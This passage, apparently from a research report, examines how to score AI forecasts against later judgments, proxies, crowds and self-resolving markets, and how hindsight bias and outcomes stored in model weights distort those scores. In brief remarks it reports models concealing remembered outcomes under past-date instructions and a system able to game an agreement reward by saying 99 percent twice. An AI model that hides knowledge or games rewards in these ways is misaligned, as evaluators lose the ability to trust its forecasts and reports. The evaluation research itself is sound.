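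Scoring predictions against a calibrated judge also takes fewer questions than scoring them against real outcomes, because the judge's probabilities vary less. Ana's expected score is 0.01 better than Ben's. Detecting that lead at two standard errors would take about 384 bills with real outcomes but 144 with the judge.

Holzmann and Klar demonstrate the same advantage with forecasts of volatility, the amount by which a price fluctuates, which cannot be observed directly. They simulated a price series and compared a forecaster who used the correct model with three who used simpler ones. With squared daily returns as the proxy for volatility, 1,000 forecasts were not enough to distinguish the correct model from the others, and the test statistics were between 0.8 and 1.0. The statistics rose to between 3.5 and 4.0, significant at the 1 percent level, when they used returns measured every five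 minutes, a proxy that is also right on average but much less noisy.

The ranking goes wrong when the judge's errors are related to the differences between the forecasters. A judge that is always 10 points too high favours whoever gives higher probabilities, so a forecaster who said 70 percent about the bills would beat Ana. If the judge is a later version of one of the competitors, it may favour that competitor because the two make the same mistakes.

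### Crowds as proxy outcomes

At launch, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts on unresolved questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms by their squared distance from the crowd's forecast on the previous day. It updated the scores nightly and switched to the real outcome once a question resolved. Karger, Chen and colleagues reasoned that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date gets closer.

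Until the crowd learns something new, this method, like any comparison with the crowd, gives a perfect score to a model that copies the market price. Good Judgment points out that several language models do this when their prompts include market forecasts. According to Bastani and colleagues, ForecastBench supplies market forecasts to its "Tournament" models but not to its "Baseline" models, so evaluators can at least examine the two groups separately. Resolution eventually corrects the scores, but not for questions that never resolve.

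In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017), Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues measured how well a crowd's forecasts can replace outcomes. They proved that scoring forecasts by their squared distance from a proxy rewards honesty if and only if the proxy equals the true probability on average. They then tested a proxy built from the forecasts themselves, using 98 geopolitical questions and 426 people from a forecasting tournament in 2013 and 2014. For each question, they averaged the forecasts from the first week and pushed the average away from 50 percent, so that 70 percent became about 84. They did this because people who hold different pieces of evidence tend to be too cautious individually, and their agreement justifies more confidence than any of them has alone.

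Witkowski and colleagues tested whether the proxy could identify the better of two forecasters. With 30 questions, they estimate that it did so 73 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than outcomes because it is less affected by luck. It did worse on larger samples, which suggests that it was somewhat biased, since asking more questions does not remove bias.

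The result is encouraging because this proxy contained no later information. It was better than individual forecasters only because it combined their knowledge. A later crowd would also know what had happened since, though it might still share the early crowd's mistakes.

If a proxy is a yes-or-no verdict with known error rates, an evaluator can correct for its errors. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a family of methods for doing this, called surrogate scoring rules. Suppose an AI judge gives a wrong yes for 20 percent of events that did not happen and a wrong no for 10 percent of those that did. Counting each yes as 1 and each no as 0, the evaluator subtracts 0.2 and divides by 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. A yes becomes about 1.14 and a no becomes about −0.29. These values average 1 for events that happened and 0 for events that didn't, so scoring forecasts against them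 ranks forecasters correctly on average. The correction assumes that, among events with the same outcome, the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the forecasts. It fails if, for example, the judge tends to give a wrong yes on the same questions where the forecaster was too confident.

### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other group to research the question and answer honestly, their best strategy is to do the same. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for long-range questions that are hard to score in the ordinary way.

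The method also has bad equilibria, in which nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. If a question asks how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, everyone could answer zero and earn the full reward. Karger, Monrad and colleagues argue that these lazy equilibria disappear if everyone knows that at least one participant will always work hard. They also say that a forecaster who has read an obscure foreign article should ignore it if the other group probably hasn't seen it, so they recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5 percent.

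Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the incentives with 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices about four weeks ahead. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups. In the first group, the five people closest to the real outcomes would each win $100. In the second, the prizes would go to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. They told the third group, a control, that accuracy would not affect its rewards.

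| Group | Median error, central forecast | Median error, full range of forecasts | Median time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Scored against the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |

The errors are standardised so that the control group's mean is zero, and lower is better. On the central forecasts, the two groups with accuracy incentives were indistinguishable (p = 0.40), and both clearly outperformed the control group. On the measure that also included estimates of the range of likely values, the group scored against outcomes did slightly better (p = 0.03). The superforecasters themselves scored −0.87 on the central measure.

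The experiment shows that people will work about as hard to match a trusted panel as to match reality. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2025) objects that the experiment did not test the central idea of reciprocal scoring, because participants predicted a separate panel of experts rather than a group like their own. The participants had good reason to think the panel knew better than they did. The result therefore supports using a well-informed judge more than it supports having equals judge each other.

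A second study did use two groups that predicted each other. In the summer of 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies' effects on deaths that year had a correlation of 0.83. Both teams expected a three-week stay-at-home order to save more lives than any other single policy. Later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked better than other measures, although the orders they examined were often less strict.

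Nobody can observe the policies' true effects, but the forecasters also predicted the total number of deaths in 2020. Their median forecast was 280,000, and the total was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but the country had already recorded nearly 317,000 by the end of September. Independent teams can therefore agree and share a large error. The policy rankings could still be right, since forecasters could underestimate the size of the epidemic but correctly judge which measures would help most.

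Gaming the rewards is a more serious problem in some similar schemes. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honest answers without knowing the truth, and found only limited and generally weak evidence that they work. In one experiment, people repeatedly received a simple signal, reported on it, and earned money based on how their reports compared with others'. They soon settled on untruthful reports that paid better, while people who received a flat fee were more honest. The flat fee had an unusual advantage, though, because the setting made gaming easy and honesty required no research.

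### Self-resolving prediction markets

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that uses its last forecast as the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own probability. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing, so nobody knows who will be last. The last forecast determines everyone's rewards, except those of the final few forecasters, who receive a flat fee.

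The reward depends on how much a forecaster improved on the previous forecast. If the previous forecast was *a*, the new one is *b* and the final one is *c*, the forecaster earns

*c* ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *c*) ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)).

Suppose the market is at 50 percent and a forecaster moves it to 70 percent. The forecaster earns about 0.17 if the final forecast is 80 percent and loses about 0.17 if it is 40 percent. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing.

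The last forecast is a reasonable proxy for the truth because the person making it has seen everyone else's forecasts and has evidence of their own. By the martingale property, an honest forecaster should expect the final forecast to equal their own on average. But a forecaster may be able to earn more by misleading later forecasters.

Srinivasan and colleagues illustrate this with a market at 50 percent. The first forecaster's private evidence could justify either 49 or 99 percent, and here it justifies 49. The second and last forecaster has almost no private evidence. If the first forecaster lies and says 99, the second believes it and also says about 99. The first forecaster's score for matching the final forecast is then about −0.06, compared with −0.69 for honesty (higher is better). The lie scores better because confident agreement earns a higher score than uncertain agreement.

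The remedy is to place enough forecasters between each person and the final judge. If each of them contributes independent evidence, the effect of one lie fades. Forecasters too close to the end for this to work receive the flat fee. Srinivasan and colleagues calculate how many forecasters are needed, which depends most on how informative their evidence is. With enough of them, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest and believes the earlier forecasts.

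The proof makes five assumptions:

- Forecasters are rational, care only about their expected reward, and know this about one another.
- They start from the same prior beliefs, and the outcome and evidence really do follow the probabilities in those beliefs.
- Different pieces of evidence lead to different forecasts, so later forecasters can work out what earlier ones knew.
- The forecasters' pieces of evidence are independent of each other once the outcome is given.
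- Every forecaster has at least some minimum amount of useful evidence, and nobody has evidence that settles the question.

The market has other equilibria besides honesty. For example, everyone could repeat the same number, although nobody after the first forecaster would then earn anything from the score. Another variant judges each forecast by the one a fixed number of places later. If that number is even, forecasters can alternate between 0 and 100 percent and collect unlimited rewards. Using one final judge for everyone prevents this, which is one reason Srinivasan and colleagues prefer it. They say the most important next step is to test the market in practice.

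### The same system as forecaster and judge

Independence is the assumption that most clearly fails when a system judges its own earlier forecast. If a model misunderstands the safety rules for tram lines, it will probably misunderstand them again next year. Asking it many times doesn't help much. If the errors in its answers have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, averaging a hundred answers removes less than a fifth of the error variance.

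The same system does start from the same prior beliefs, but the theorem also requires those beliefs to be correct. The market's rules are designed to make people report honestly, which can't correct a mistaken prior. For example, a model might believe that 90 percent of tram lines open on time when only half do. It could then report its beliefs honestly in January and again in June and be far too optimistic both times.

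The assumption of rationality is doubtful too. Each forecaster in the market must infer the evidence behind earlier forecasts and weight it correctly. Models don't do this reliably if they rely too heavily on an old forecast or treat their old notes as established facts.

A system that judges its own predictions can also control both sides of the comparison. The market pays a separate judge a flat fee. If a developer rewards one system for making its two answers match, the system can say 99 percent both times, which is a serious problem if the reward is used in training. An evaluator can avoid this incentive by recording the answers without giving the system a reason to make them agree, but both answers can still contain the same errors.

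A better test would keep the first system's forecasts and give its stored evidence, along with later news, to a panel of several models from other developers. The panel's average judgment could then be used to score every system being evaluated. The models may still share some errors because they learn from much of the same text, so the evaluator should first check the panel on resolved questions. The original system can also make a later judgment, and comparing it with the panel's would show where the system has kept a belief that the other models reject.

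## Hindsight bias: how knowing the outcome changes the later judgment

Hindsight bias makes an outcome look more predictable to people who know it than it was beforehand. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, give the example of a patient who sues her doctor for missing a tumour on an X-ray. A second doctor, who has seen a later X-ray that clearly shows the tumour, testifies that the first should have noticed it. The later X-ray can help decide how to treat the patient now, but it is a poor basis for judging a doctor who had not seen it.

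The same goes for an AI system's later judgments. A new forecast should use everything the system has learned since the old one, so using hindsight there is not a mistake. Recollections, hindsight probabilities and evaluations are about the past, and knowing the outcome can distort all of them. When the council asks in April 2029 what probability the evidence available in January 2027 supported, the system has to disregard what it now knows about the flood and the late opening.

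Raising a probability after the event is sometimes correct. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) imagine someone drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, putting each one back. The first four draws give two of each colour, and the fifth is blue. Before the fifth draw, the evidence supported a 50 percent chance of blue. The fifth draw is evidence that the urn holds more blue balls than red, so the best estimate of what the chance had been all along rises to about 57 percent, if every mix was equally likely at the start. Both estimates are right, but an evaluator needs the 50 percent estimate to judge whether a forecast was reasonable.

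### Three components

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three components. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that, given the circumstances, the event had to happen. Foreseeability is the belief that one knew it would happen, or could have known.

These match three of the questions the council could ask about its tram line. Memory distortion affects the recollection, as when the system reports its earlier forecast as 55 percent instead of 70 after the line has opened late. Inevitability affects the hindsight probability. Foreseeability affects the evaluation, because a judge who thinks anyone could have foreseen the flood will rate the bus advice too harshly.

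Psychologists disagree about how separate the components are. Roese and Vohs treat them as levels, so that someone who believes they foresaw an event also tends to think it was bound to happen, but not the other way round. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* describes them as independent effects that can occur alone or together. On either view, a system can pass a test for one component and fail a test for another.

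### Experiments with people

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003) gave students in Israel a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. One group did not learn the outcome. Each of the other four groups read a final sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four read something false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account. The table shows the average answers of one set of students.

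| Outcome of the campaign | Students who did not know the outcome | Students who believed this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurka victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several sets of students. In all 24, the outcome seemed more likely to students who believed it had happened. On average, this belief raised the estimated probability by 10.8 percentage points and roughly doubled the odds. It also changed how relevant the students found the evidence. For example, they rated the relevance of the fact that British officers had learned caution only after heavy setbacks. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.8 among those who believed the British had won and 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkas had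 won.

This does not prove that the students made a mistake, because an outcome can be evidence about the odds, as with the urn. Fischhoff therefore gave another 80 students the accounts with an outcome attached and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. According to Fischhoff's overview *Hindsight* (1974), their answers still leaned towards the outcome. In a third experiment, students who knew the outcome had to guess what people who did not know it had answered, and their guesses leaned towards it too, so the bias also affects judgments of other people's forecasts.

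In 1972 Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to estimate the probabilities of 15 possible results of President Nixon's upcoming visit to China, such as a meeting with Mao, or 15 possible results of his upcoming visit to the Soviet Union. Weeks or months after the trips, they unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their probabilities, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten.

About three quarters of the students tended to recall higher probabilities than they had given to events they believed had happened. The effect was weaker for events they believed had not happened, where 57 percent tended to recall lower probabilities than they had given. The first effect seemed to become more common over time: 67 percent of students showed it after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months.

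The lines Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers give a rough idea of the size of the distortion. A student who had said 70 percent would recall about 80 percent after concluding that the event had happened, and about 51 percent after concluding that it had not. A student who had said 20 percent would recall about 61 percent in the first case and about 20 percent in the second. The students had originally given very low probabilities to many events that then took place, but they remembered doing so for hardly any of them.

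Later research suggests the bias is usually modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between judgments and knowledge of the outcome, equivalent to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Almanac questions, about facts such as the distance between two cities, can produce unusually large effects.

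Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. The replication atlas on FORRT's page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists a success by Chen and colleagues (2021), with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. It also lists a failure by Seda and colleagues (2025), who tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with an effect of 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all their comparisons. A second listed failure, by Pinto (2024), may be the same experiment, since both entries concern depressive symptoms and describe the result in nearly the same words. The bias is probably real in people, but its size varies too much from task to task to justify a standard correction.

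### The effect on the score

Suppose the evidence supported a probability of 70 percent, and the forecaster said exactly that. A judge with hindsight bias later puts the warranted probability at 90 percent if the event happened and 50 percent if it did not. Either way, the squared gap between the forecast and the later judgment is 0.2² = 0.04. The forecaster made no error, but it gets the penalty an unbiased judge would give a forecaster that was off by 20 points on every question.

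Hindsight probabilities are meant to take luck out of the score, but hindsight bias puts some of it back. Let *r* be the warranted probability, and suppose the judge moves a share *k* of the way from *r* to the outcome. The average penalty for a perfect forecaster is then *k*²*r*(1 − *r*). If *r* is 70 percent and *k* is one half, the judge's probability is 85 percent when the event happens and 35 percent when it doesn't, and the penalty averages 0.0525. If *k* is 1, the judge is completely biased and its probability simply matches the outcome, at 100 or 0 percent, so the average penalty is 0.21, the ordinary expected Brier score.

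A judge that always moves the same share of the way from the warranted probability toward the known outcome still ranks forecasters correctly over many questions. When the warranted probability is 70 percent, for example, its answers average 70 percent, which satisfies Holzmann and Klar's condition for a proxy.

The judge that answers 90 or 50 percent does not meet that condition. The event happens 70 percent of the time, so the judge's answers average 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78 percent. A forecaster who says 78 percent gets an average penalty of about 0.034, lower than the 0.04 for a forecaster who correctly says 70 percent. A judge that resembled Fischhoff and Beyth's students would make this kind of error with unlikely events. For an event with a 20 percent chance, the students' lines give answers that average about 28 percent, so forecasters who exaggerated small risks would have an advantage.

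An evaluator can measure hindsight bias with Fischhoff's design. Two copies of the judge receive the same stored evidence, but one is told that the event happened and the other that it did not. Each estimates how likely the evidence made the event. Because only the stated outcome differs, any systematic difference between their estimates is hindsight bias. One of the stated outcomes is false, so the test needs events whose outcomes the model does not already know.

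### Recollections and locked records

A distorted recollection can make a forecaster look better than it was. Suppose a system gave an event a 40 percent probability when the evidence supported 70 percent, and the event happened. The squared gap between those probabilities is 0.09. If the system later reports its original forecast as 65 percent, and the evaluator uses that number, the squared gap shrinks to 0.0025.

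Hindsight bias also affects memories of confidence. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people tried to remember how confident they had felt before a task, and their memories had shifted towards their actual performance. Calibration measured from those memories would look better than it was.

An evaluator can easily eliminate errors in recalling an AI system's forecast by storing the forecast, its date and the reasons for it where the system cannot alter them, and later taking the original probability from that record. Without a record, the system can only guess what it forecast, and that guess is a probability estimated in hindsight, subject to the same bias.

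A locked record doesn't stop a judge from seeing the outcome as inevitable. The judge can read that the forecast was 40 percent and still conclude that any competent forecaster would have said 90. Scientists use a similar practice called preregistration, in which they publish their predictions before collecting data. Blank and colleagues, in a 2026 study quoted by Rubin, describe their work as the first test of whether preregistration protects against hindsight bias. They found no support for the idea. They also suspect that researchers have overestimated how general the bias is, so there may have been little of it to prevent.

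The evaluator should also keep the record from the judge, which might otherwise favour its own earlier answer.

### Outcomes stored in a model's weights

A model can have information about an outcome that nobody has mentioned in the conversation. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, asked Llama 3.3 70B whether a company's share price had risen or fallen on a given day, giving it only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99 percent. The shares rose by as much as roughly 318 percent that day, after news of a government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs.

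The model's training text almost certainly covered the jump. That text contains the original announcement and the many articles written afterwards, so a model learns about the loan and the price rise together. Roese and Vohs describe something similar in human memory, where connecting a result to older knowledge strengthens the parts that fit it. If an evaluator asked this model how promising the loan looked on 28 July, the answer would come from weights already shaped by text about what happened next.

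Gao et al. also found signs that stored outcomes influence forecasts. When Llama predicted share returns from news headlines, its predictions were more strongly linked to actual returns for the companies and dates where it was most likely to answer that it recalled the result. An increase of one standard deviation in this likelihood strengthened the link by about a third. This effect disappeared for dates after the model's training ended.

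The stored knowledge need not include the exact outcome. In *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026), 15 models received monthly snapshots of economic data and suggested hypotheses about which way the market would go. Jia measured how much more often each model was pessimistic about crisis months, such as those in late 2008, than about calm ones. Adding the date to otherwise identical data widened this gap in all six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025. It had no significant effect in any of the three 2024 models for which the test gave a usable result.

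Jia then shifted the dates on real data by five and a half years. Affected models became more pessimistic when the false date fell in a crisis, even though the figures came from another time, and their written answers often mentioned the false year. A date can therefore bring a model's overall impression of a period into its judgment. Telling a judge to imagine that it is January 2027 may likewise bring in what it knows about later events.

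### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to disregard later knowledge, but this works badly. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared pretended ignorance with real ignorance, using 477 forecasting questions and nine models. Instructions to ignore anything after a cutoff date left a 52 percent gap in performance between the two. Step-by-step reasoning did not suppress the knowledge, even when the written reasoning contained no explicit reference to later events. Reasoning models wrote better-looking reasoning but were worse at imitating ignorance.

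An example in *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) shows why reading a model's reasoning is not enough to tell whether it remembered the outcome. The prompt gave the date as 15 May 2005 and included the latest figures for American interest rates, growth and inflation. The instructions were to use no other knowledge from after May 2002 and to predict the Federal Reserve's interest rate in May 2006. The model Kimi K2 explained how the Fed had behaved in the 1990s and answered 5.0 percent, which was the actual rate. The explanation would look the same whether the model had worked out the rate or remembered it.

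Eliseev and Seleznev tell the two apart by asking the question many times, then repeating it with the same figures and ban but a current date set far beyond the model's release. A model that obeyed the ban should give the same range of answers both times. None of the models they tested did. The test is a little harsh, because a forecaster who believed their knowledge was decades out of date might reasonably answer differently, but the result is still a good reason not to trust the instruction.

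Asking a model what it knows does not solve the problem either. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Excluding cases where repeating last month's number would work, GPT-5 answered 76 percent correctly, compared with about 27 percent for guessing. Yet it said it knew only 38 percent, and it answered correctly on 61 percent of the facts it said it did not know.

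When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if on a past date, the share of answers in which it said it already knew the outcome fell from 39 percent to 1 percent, but its accuracy hardly changed. The instruction stopped nearly all the admissions without removing the knowledge, so a remembered outcome would look like a successful prediction. This resembles human hindsight bias, in which people feel they knew the outcome all along.

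It is also hard to tell where a model's knowledge ends. Llama 3.3 70B has a stated training cutoff of December 2023, and in the share-price test it kept committing to answers for dates up to about then. Qian and colleagues found that its accuracy on their facts fell to chance after mid-2021, although it continued to claim knowledge of facts into early 2023. The studies used different facts, and the share-price test measures how readily a model commits to an answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct. An evaluator who needs a judge that doesn't know an outcome should test it on events from the same period and subject, rather than rely on the developer's stated cutoff or the model's own statements about what it knows.

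Telling a model to ignore information can move its answer further from the one it would have given without that information. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without details of race and gender. Adding the details changed the answers by an average of 3.85 in log-odds, enough to move an even chance to 98 percent. The difference from the answers given without the details grew to 4.64 when they told the model to ignore the details, and to 9.24 when they asked what it would have decided without knowing them.

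The instructions reduced some of the average favouritism towards particular groups, so the model's corrections went in roughly the right direction, but it could not determine how much correction each case needed. The experiment concerned race and gender rather than outcomes, and newer models may do better. But to give a hindsight probability, a model must likewise guess accurately what it would have thought without a certain fact.

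### A direct test of hindsight bias in models

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) measures hindsight bias much as psychologists do. Jhang gave models 90 everyday situations, each with two possible consequences, and asked how likely each consequence was. In separate conversations, Jhang told the model that one consequence had happened, then told it to set this aside and estimate how likely that consequence was from the situation alone. Hindsight bias would make the second estimate higher than the first.

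It was slightly lower on average in all four set-ups that reached this test: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning effort. The statistical lower bounds on the average fall ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 points across the set-ups. When Jhang removed the instruction to set the outcome aside, Sonnet's answers were 3.9 points higher, and Gemini's at the higher reasoning setting were 0.9 points higher. This is consistent with models overcorrecting when warned, as GPT-4.1 did with race and gender, but Jhang does not identify a cause.

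The experiment tests the inevitability component directly, but only in small common-sense problems. The models had made no earlier forecasts to recall or justify, and had no long file of evidence to reinterpret. Jhang also cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which models compared clinical timelines and their judgments did shift toward hindsight bias.

These results may differ from the failures of pretended ignorance because of how the model learned the outcome. In Jhang's test, the outcome was a single sentence in the prompt, so the model could identify what to discount. An outcome learned in training may have affected the model's assessment of every piece of evidence, leaving no single sentence to discount. If so, a judge whose training included the aftermath poses a greater danger to a retrospective check than one that has just read the result. A three-point shift caused by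 a sentence in the prompt would add only 0.0009 to the squared gap.

### Judges who do not know the outcome

People cannot forget an outcome on request, but an evaluator can put the question to a copy of the model that has not been given the outcome. Christian and Mazor let models send a rewritten question to a fresh copy of themselves, which could not take race or gender into account if the message contained no information about them. The models did not do this reliably. When instructed to ignore such details, GPT-4.1 called its copy in only 24 percent of cases, and the messages to copies sometimes still contained gendered pronouns. The evaluator should therefore remove the outcome from the material beforehand instead of relying on the judging model to do it.

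For outcomes, the file should contain only what the forecaster could have read before the forecast. Leaving out just the result is not enough. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes experiments by Groß and colleagues in which people's recollections of their estimates shifted after they learned facts about *other* things of the same kind. The same learning also improved their estimates of new items, so the bias seems to be a side effect of useful learning. A judge that reads about delays on other tram lines in 2028 may get better at forecasting but worse at judging what was reasonable in January 2027.

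Hindsight can also bias the selection of evidence for the later judgment. A person who chooses the evidence after the flood will tend to include the survey that warned of water in the tunnel and leave out a dozen reassuring reports, just as Fischhoff's students changed their minds about which facts were relevant. Saving the forecaster's search results on the day of the forecast prevents this. If the evaluator wants to know what the forecaster missed, a separate researcher can save a wider set of documents on the same day.

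Restricting the file does not help if the outcome is in the judge's weights. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, tried to reduce the outcome's influence by finding and strengthening patterns of internal activity linked to awareness of dates. The models then revealed fewer later events in open-ended tasks, such as guessing which companies a firm would want to buy. But the method did not reliably change their answers to prediction-market questions. Merchant and Levy suspect that the weights may not contain what people expected at the time, in which case suppressing the outcome cannot recover it.

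The remaining option is to use a model whose training ended before the outcome. Researchers have built some models for this purpose by training them only on old text, but those that Qian and colleagues tested were small and scored near chance even on facts from within their training period. A better choice is a capable model that its developer released before the event and has kept available.

The model that made a forecast is nearly useless as a blind judge of it, meaning one that doesn't know the outcome. With the same weights, prompt and documents, it is answering the original question again and will probably repeat any mistake. A blind judge adds something only if it differs from the forecaster in another way, such as by reasoning better, spending longer on the question or reading documents that the forecaster missed. It can then show whether the forecaster used the available evidence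 well, but comparing the forecast with later evidence requires a new forecast or the outcome.

Some questions, such as how the flood spoiled the council's plans for the buses, require a judge who knows what happened. Roese and Vohs report that encouraging people to consider other explanations for an outcome can reduce the bias. They also note that a good causal story strengthens it, which suggests asking the judge for a probability before an explanation. Both ideas come from research on people and would need testing on models.

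If the evaluator can plan ahead, it is simpler to ask for the later judgment before the outcome occurs. A stronger model that appears in mid-2027 could judge the documents saved in January while the flood is still months away, and the council could store its answer with the original forecast.

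## Errors that the earlier and later judgments share

If the council asks for a new forecast in January 2028, before anyone knows whether the tram line will open on time, hindsight bias can't distort the answer. But the system may repeat the mistake behind its first forecast, stick to its first answer just to be consistent, or judge its own work too kindly. It can make these errors without knowing the outcome, so hiding the outcome doesn't prevent them.

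### Stable biases

A bias that adds the same number of points to both forecasts disappears when an evaluator subtracts one from the other. Suppose the right probabilities for the tram line were 60 percent in 2027 and 30 percent in 2028, and the system gave 70 and 40. The 30-point revision is correct, although both forecasts are 10 points too high.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for biases of this kind by asking opposite questions. For 60 invented situations, they asked 16 models for the probability of a good outcome, such as passing an exam, and separately for the probability of the bad one, not passing it. The two answers should add up to 100 percent. Their measure, called skew, is

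skew = *P*(good) − (100 − *P*(bad)).

A model that gives 60 percent for passing and 50 percent for not passing has a skew of +10.

Every model's skew differed significantly from zero. It was positive for 14 models, from 4.2 points for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, and negative for Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). Skew is the sum of the two probabilities minus 100, so it doesn't justify Cho and Koshiyama's description of models with positive skew as optimistic and those with negative skew as pessimistic. A model that gave every student a 90 percent chance of passing and a 10 percent chance of failing would have a skew of zero, however optimistic it was. If it instead gave a 50 percent chance of passing and a 70 percent chance of failing, its skew would be +20, even though it rated failure more likely. A positive skew shows only that at least one of the two probabilities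 is too high. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini gave high probabilities to both good and bad outcomes.

The bias is stable. Making the answers more random changed the skew of the two models tested by at most one point. The standard deviation of the skew was 7.2 points between models, but only 1.5 points between languages for the same model. When Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic, its average estimate fell by only 3.6 points, compared with a skew of 10. The skew vanished only when the description of the situation stated the probability. A model that answers the same question twice, a year apart, will therefore probably make much the same error both times.

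A successor model may have a different bias. Cho and Koshiyama compared raw models with the chat versions that developers train from them. The further training lowered the skew of all five Qwen models by 6 to 16 points and raised that of all four Llama models by 15 to 41 points. A change of training method could therefore change the tram forecast even with no new information.

An evaluator can catch part of this by asking on each date about both the line opening on time and the line opening late. If the system gives a 70 percent chance that the line will open on time and a 50 percent chance that it won't, the second answer implies a 50 percent chance of opening on time, and the average of the two is 60 percent. Averaging reduces the effect of a tendency to overstate whichever outcome the question names, but it doesn't correct real optimism, because a system that wrongly answers 80 and 20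 percent in both years gives answers that add up to 100.

### A visible first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, tested whether showing a model its earlier answer makes it more likely to keep that answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then gave it advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. They sometimes showed Gemma its first answer and sometimes replaced that answer with "xx".

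Gemma changed its first answer 13 percent of the time when that answer was visible and 33 percent of the time when it was hidden. When the advice contradicted the first answer, Gemma changed it 39 percent of the time if it was visible and 85 percent if it was hidden. In some trials the advice was blank and so gave no new information. In those trials, Gemma never changed a visible answer, and its confidence in that answer was 21 points too high on average. When the answer was hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right.

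Gemma wasn't simply copying the visible answer. In an easy test that asked which of two numbers was even, Kumaran and colleagues replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one, and Gemma switched away from the wrong answer 75 percent of the time. Its bias toward keeping a visible answer also depended on whether the answer was presented as its own. When they told Gemma that the visible answer to a latitude question came from another model, it changed the answer about as often as when the answer was hidden.

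GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to stick to an answer when they could see it. All of these models are old, and the questions were about facts rather than future events. In the FutureSim experiment, newer agents stayed too close to bad forecasts that a different model had made. Attributing a forecast to someone else may therefore not be enough to keep a system from staying too close to it, and leaving the forecast out is safer.

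When its first answer was hidden, Gemma also overreacted to advice that contradicted it. Suppose Gemma is 80 percent sure of an answer, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. By Bayes' theorem, Gemma's confidence should fall to about 63 percent. On average, its confidence changed 2.58 times as much as it should have after contrary advice. In this example, a change that large would lower its confidence from 80 to 37 percent and reverse its answer. Advice that agreed with Gemma had only about 1.1 times the proper effect.

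The two biases partly cancel each other. After contrary advice, Gemma's confidence in its original choice was about 9 points too high if it could see that choice and 30 points too low if it couldn't. Hiding the earlier forecast therefore doesn't guarantee a better later one. An evaluator who hides it should also give the system all the evidence, because a single dissenting article might have far too much influence.

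### Leniency towards its own work

When the council asks the system to rate its own advice about the buses, the rating may reflect self-preference, which is researchers' term for a model's tendency to favour its own answers. A model may show this tendency simply because its answers are better.

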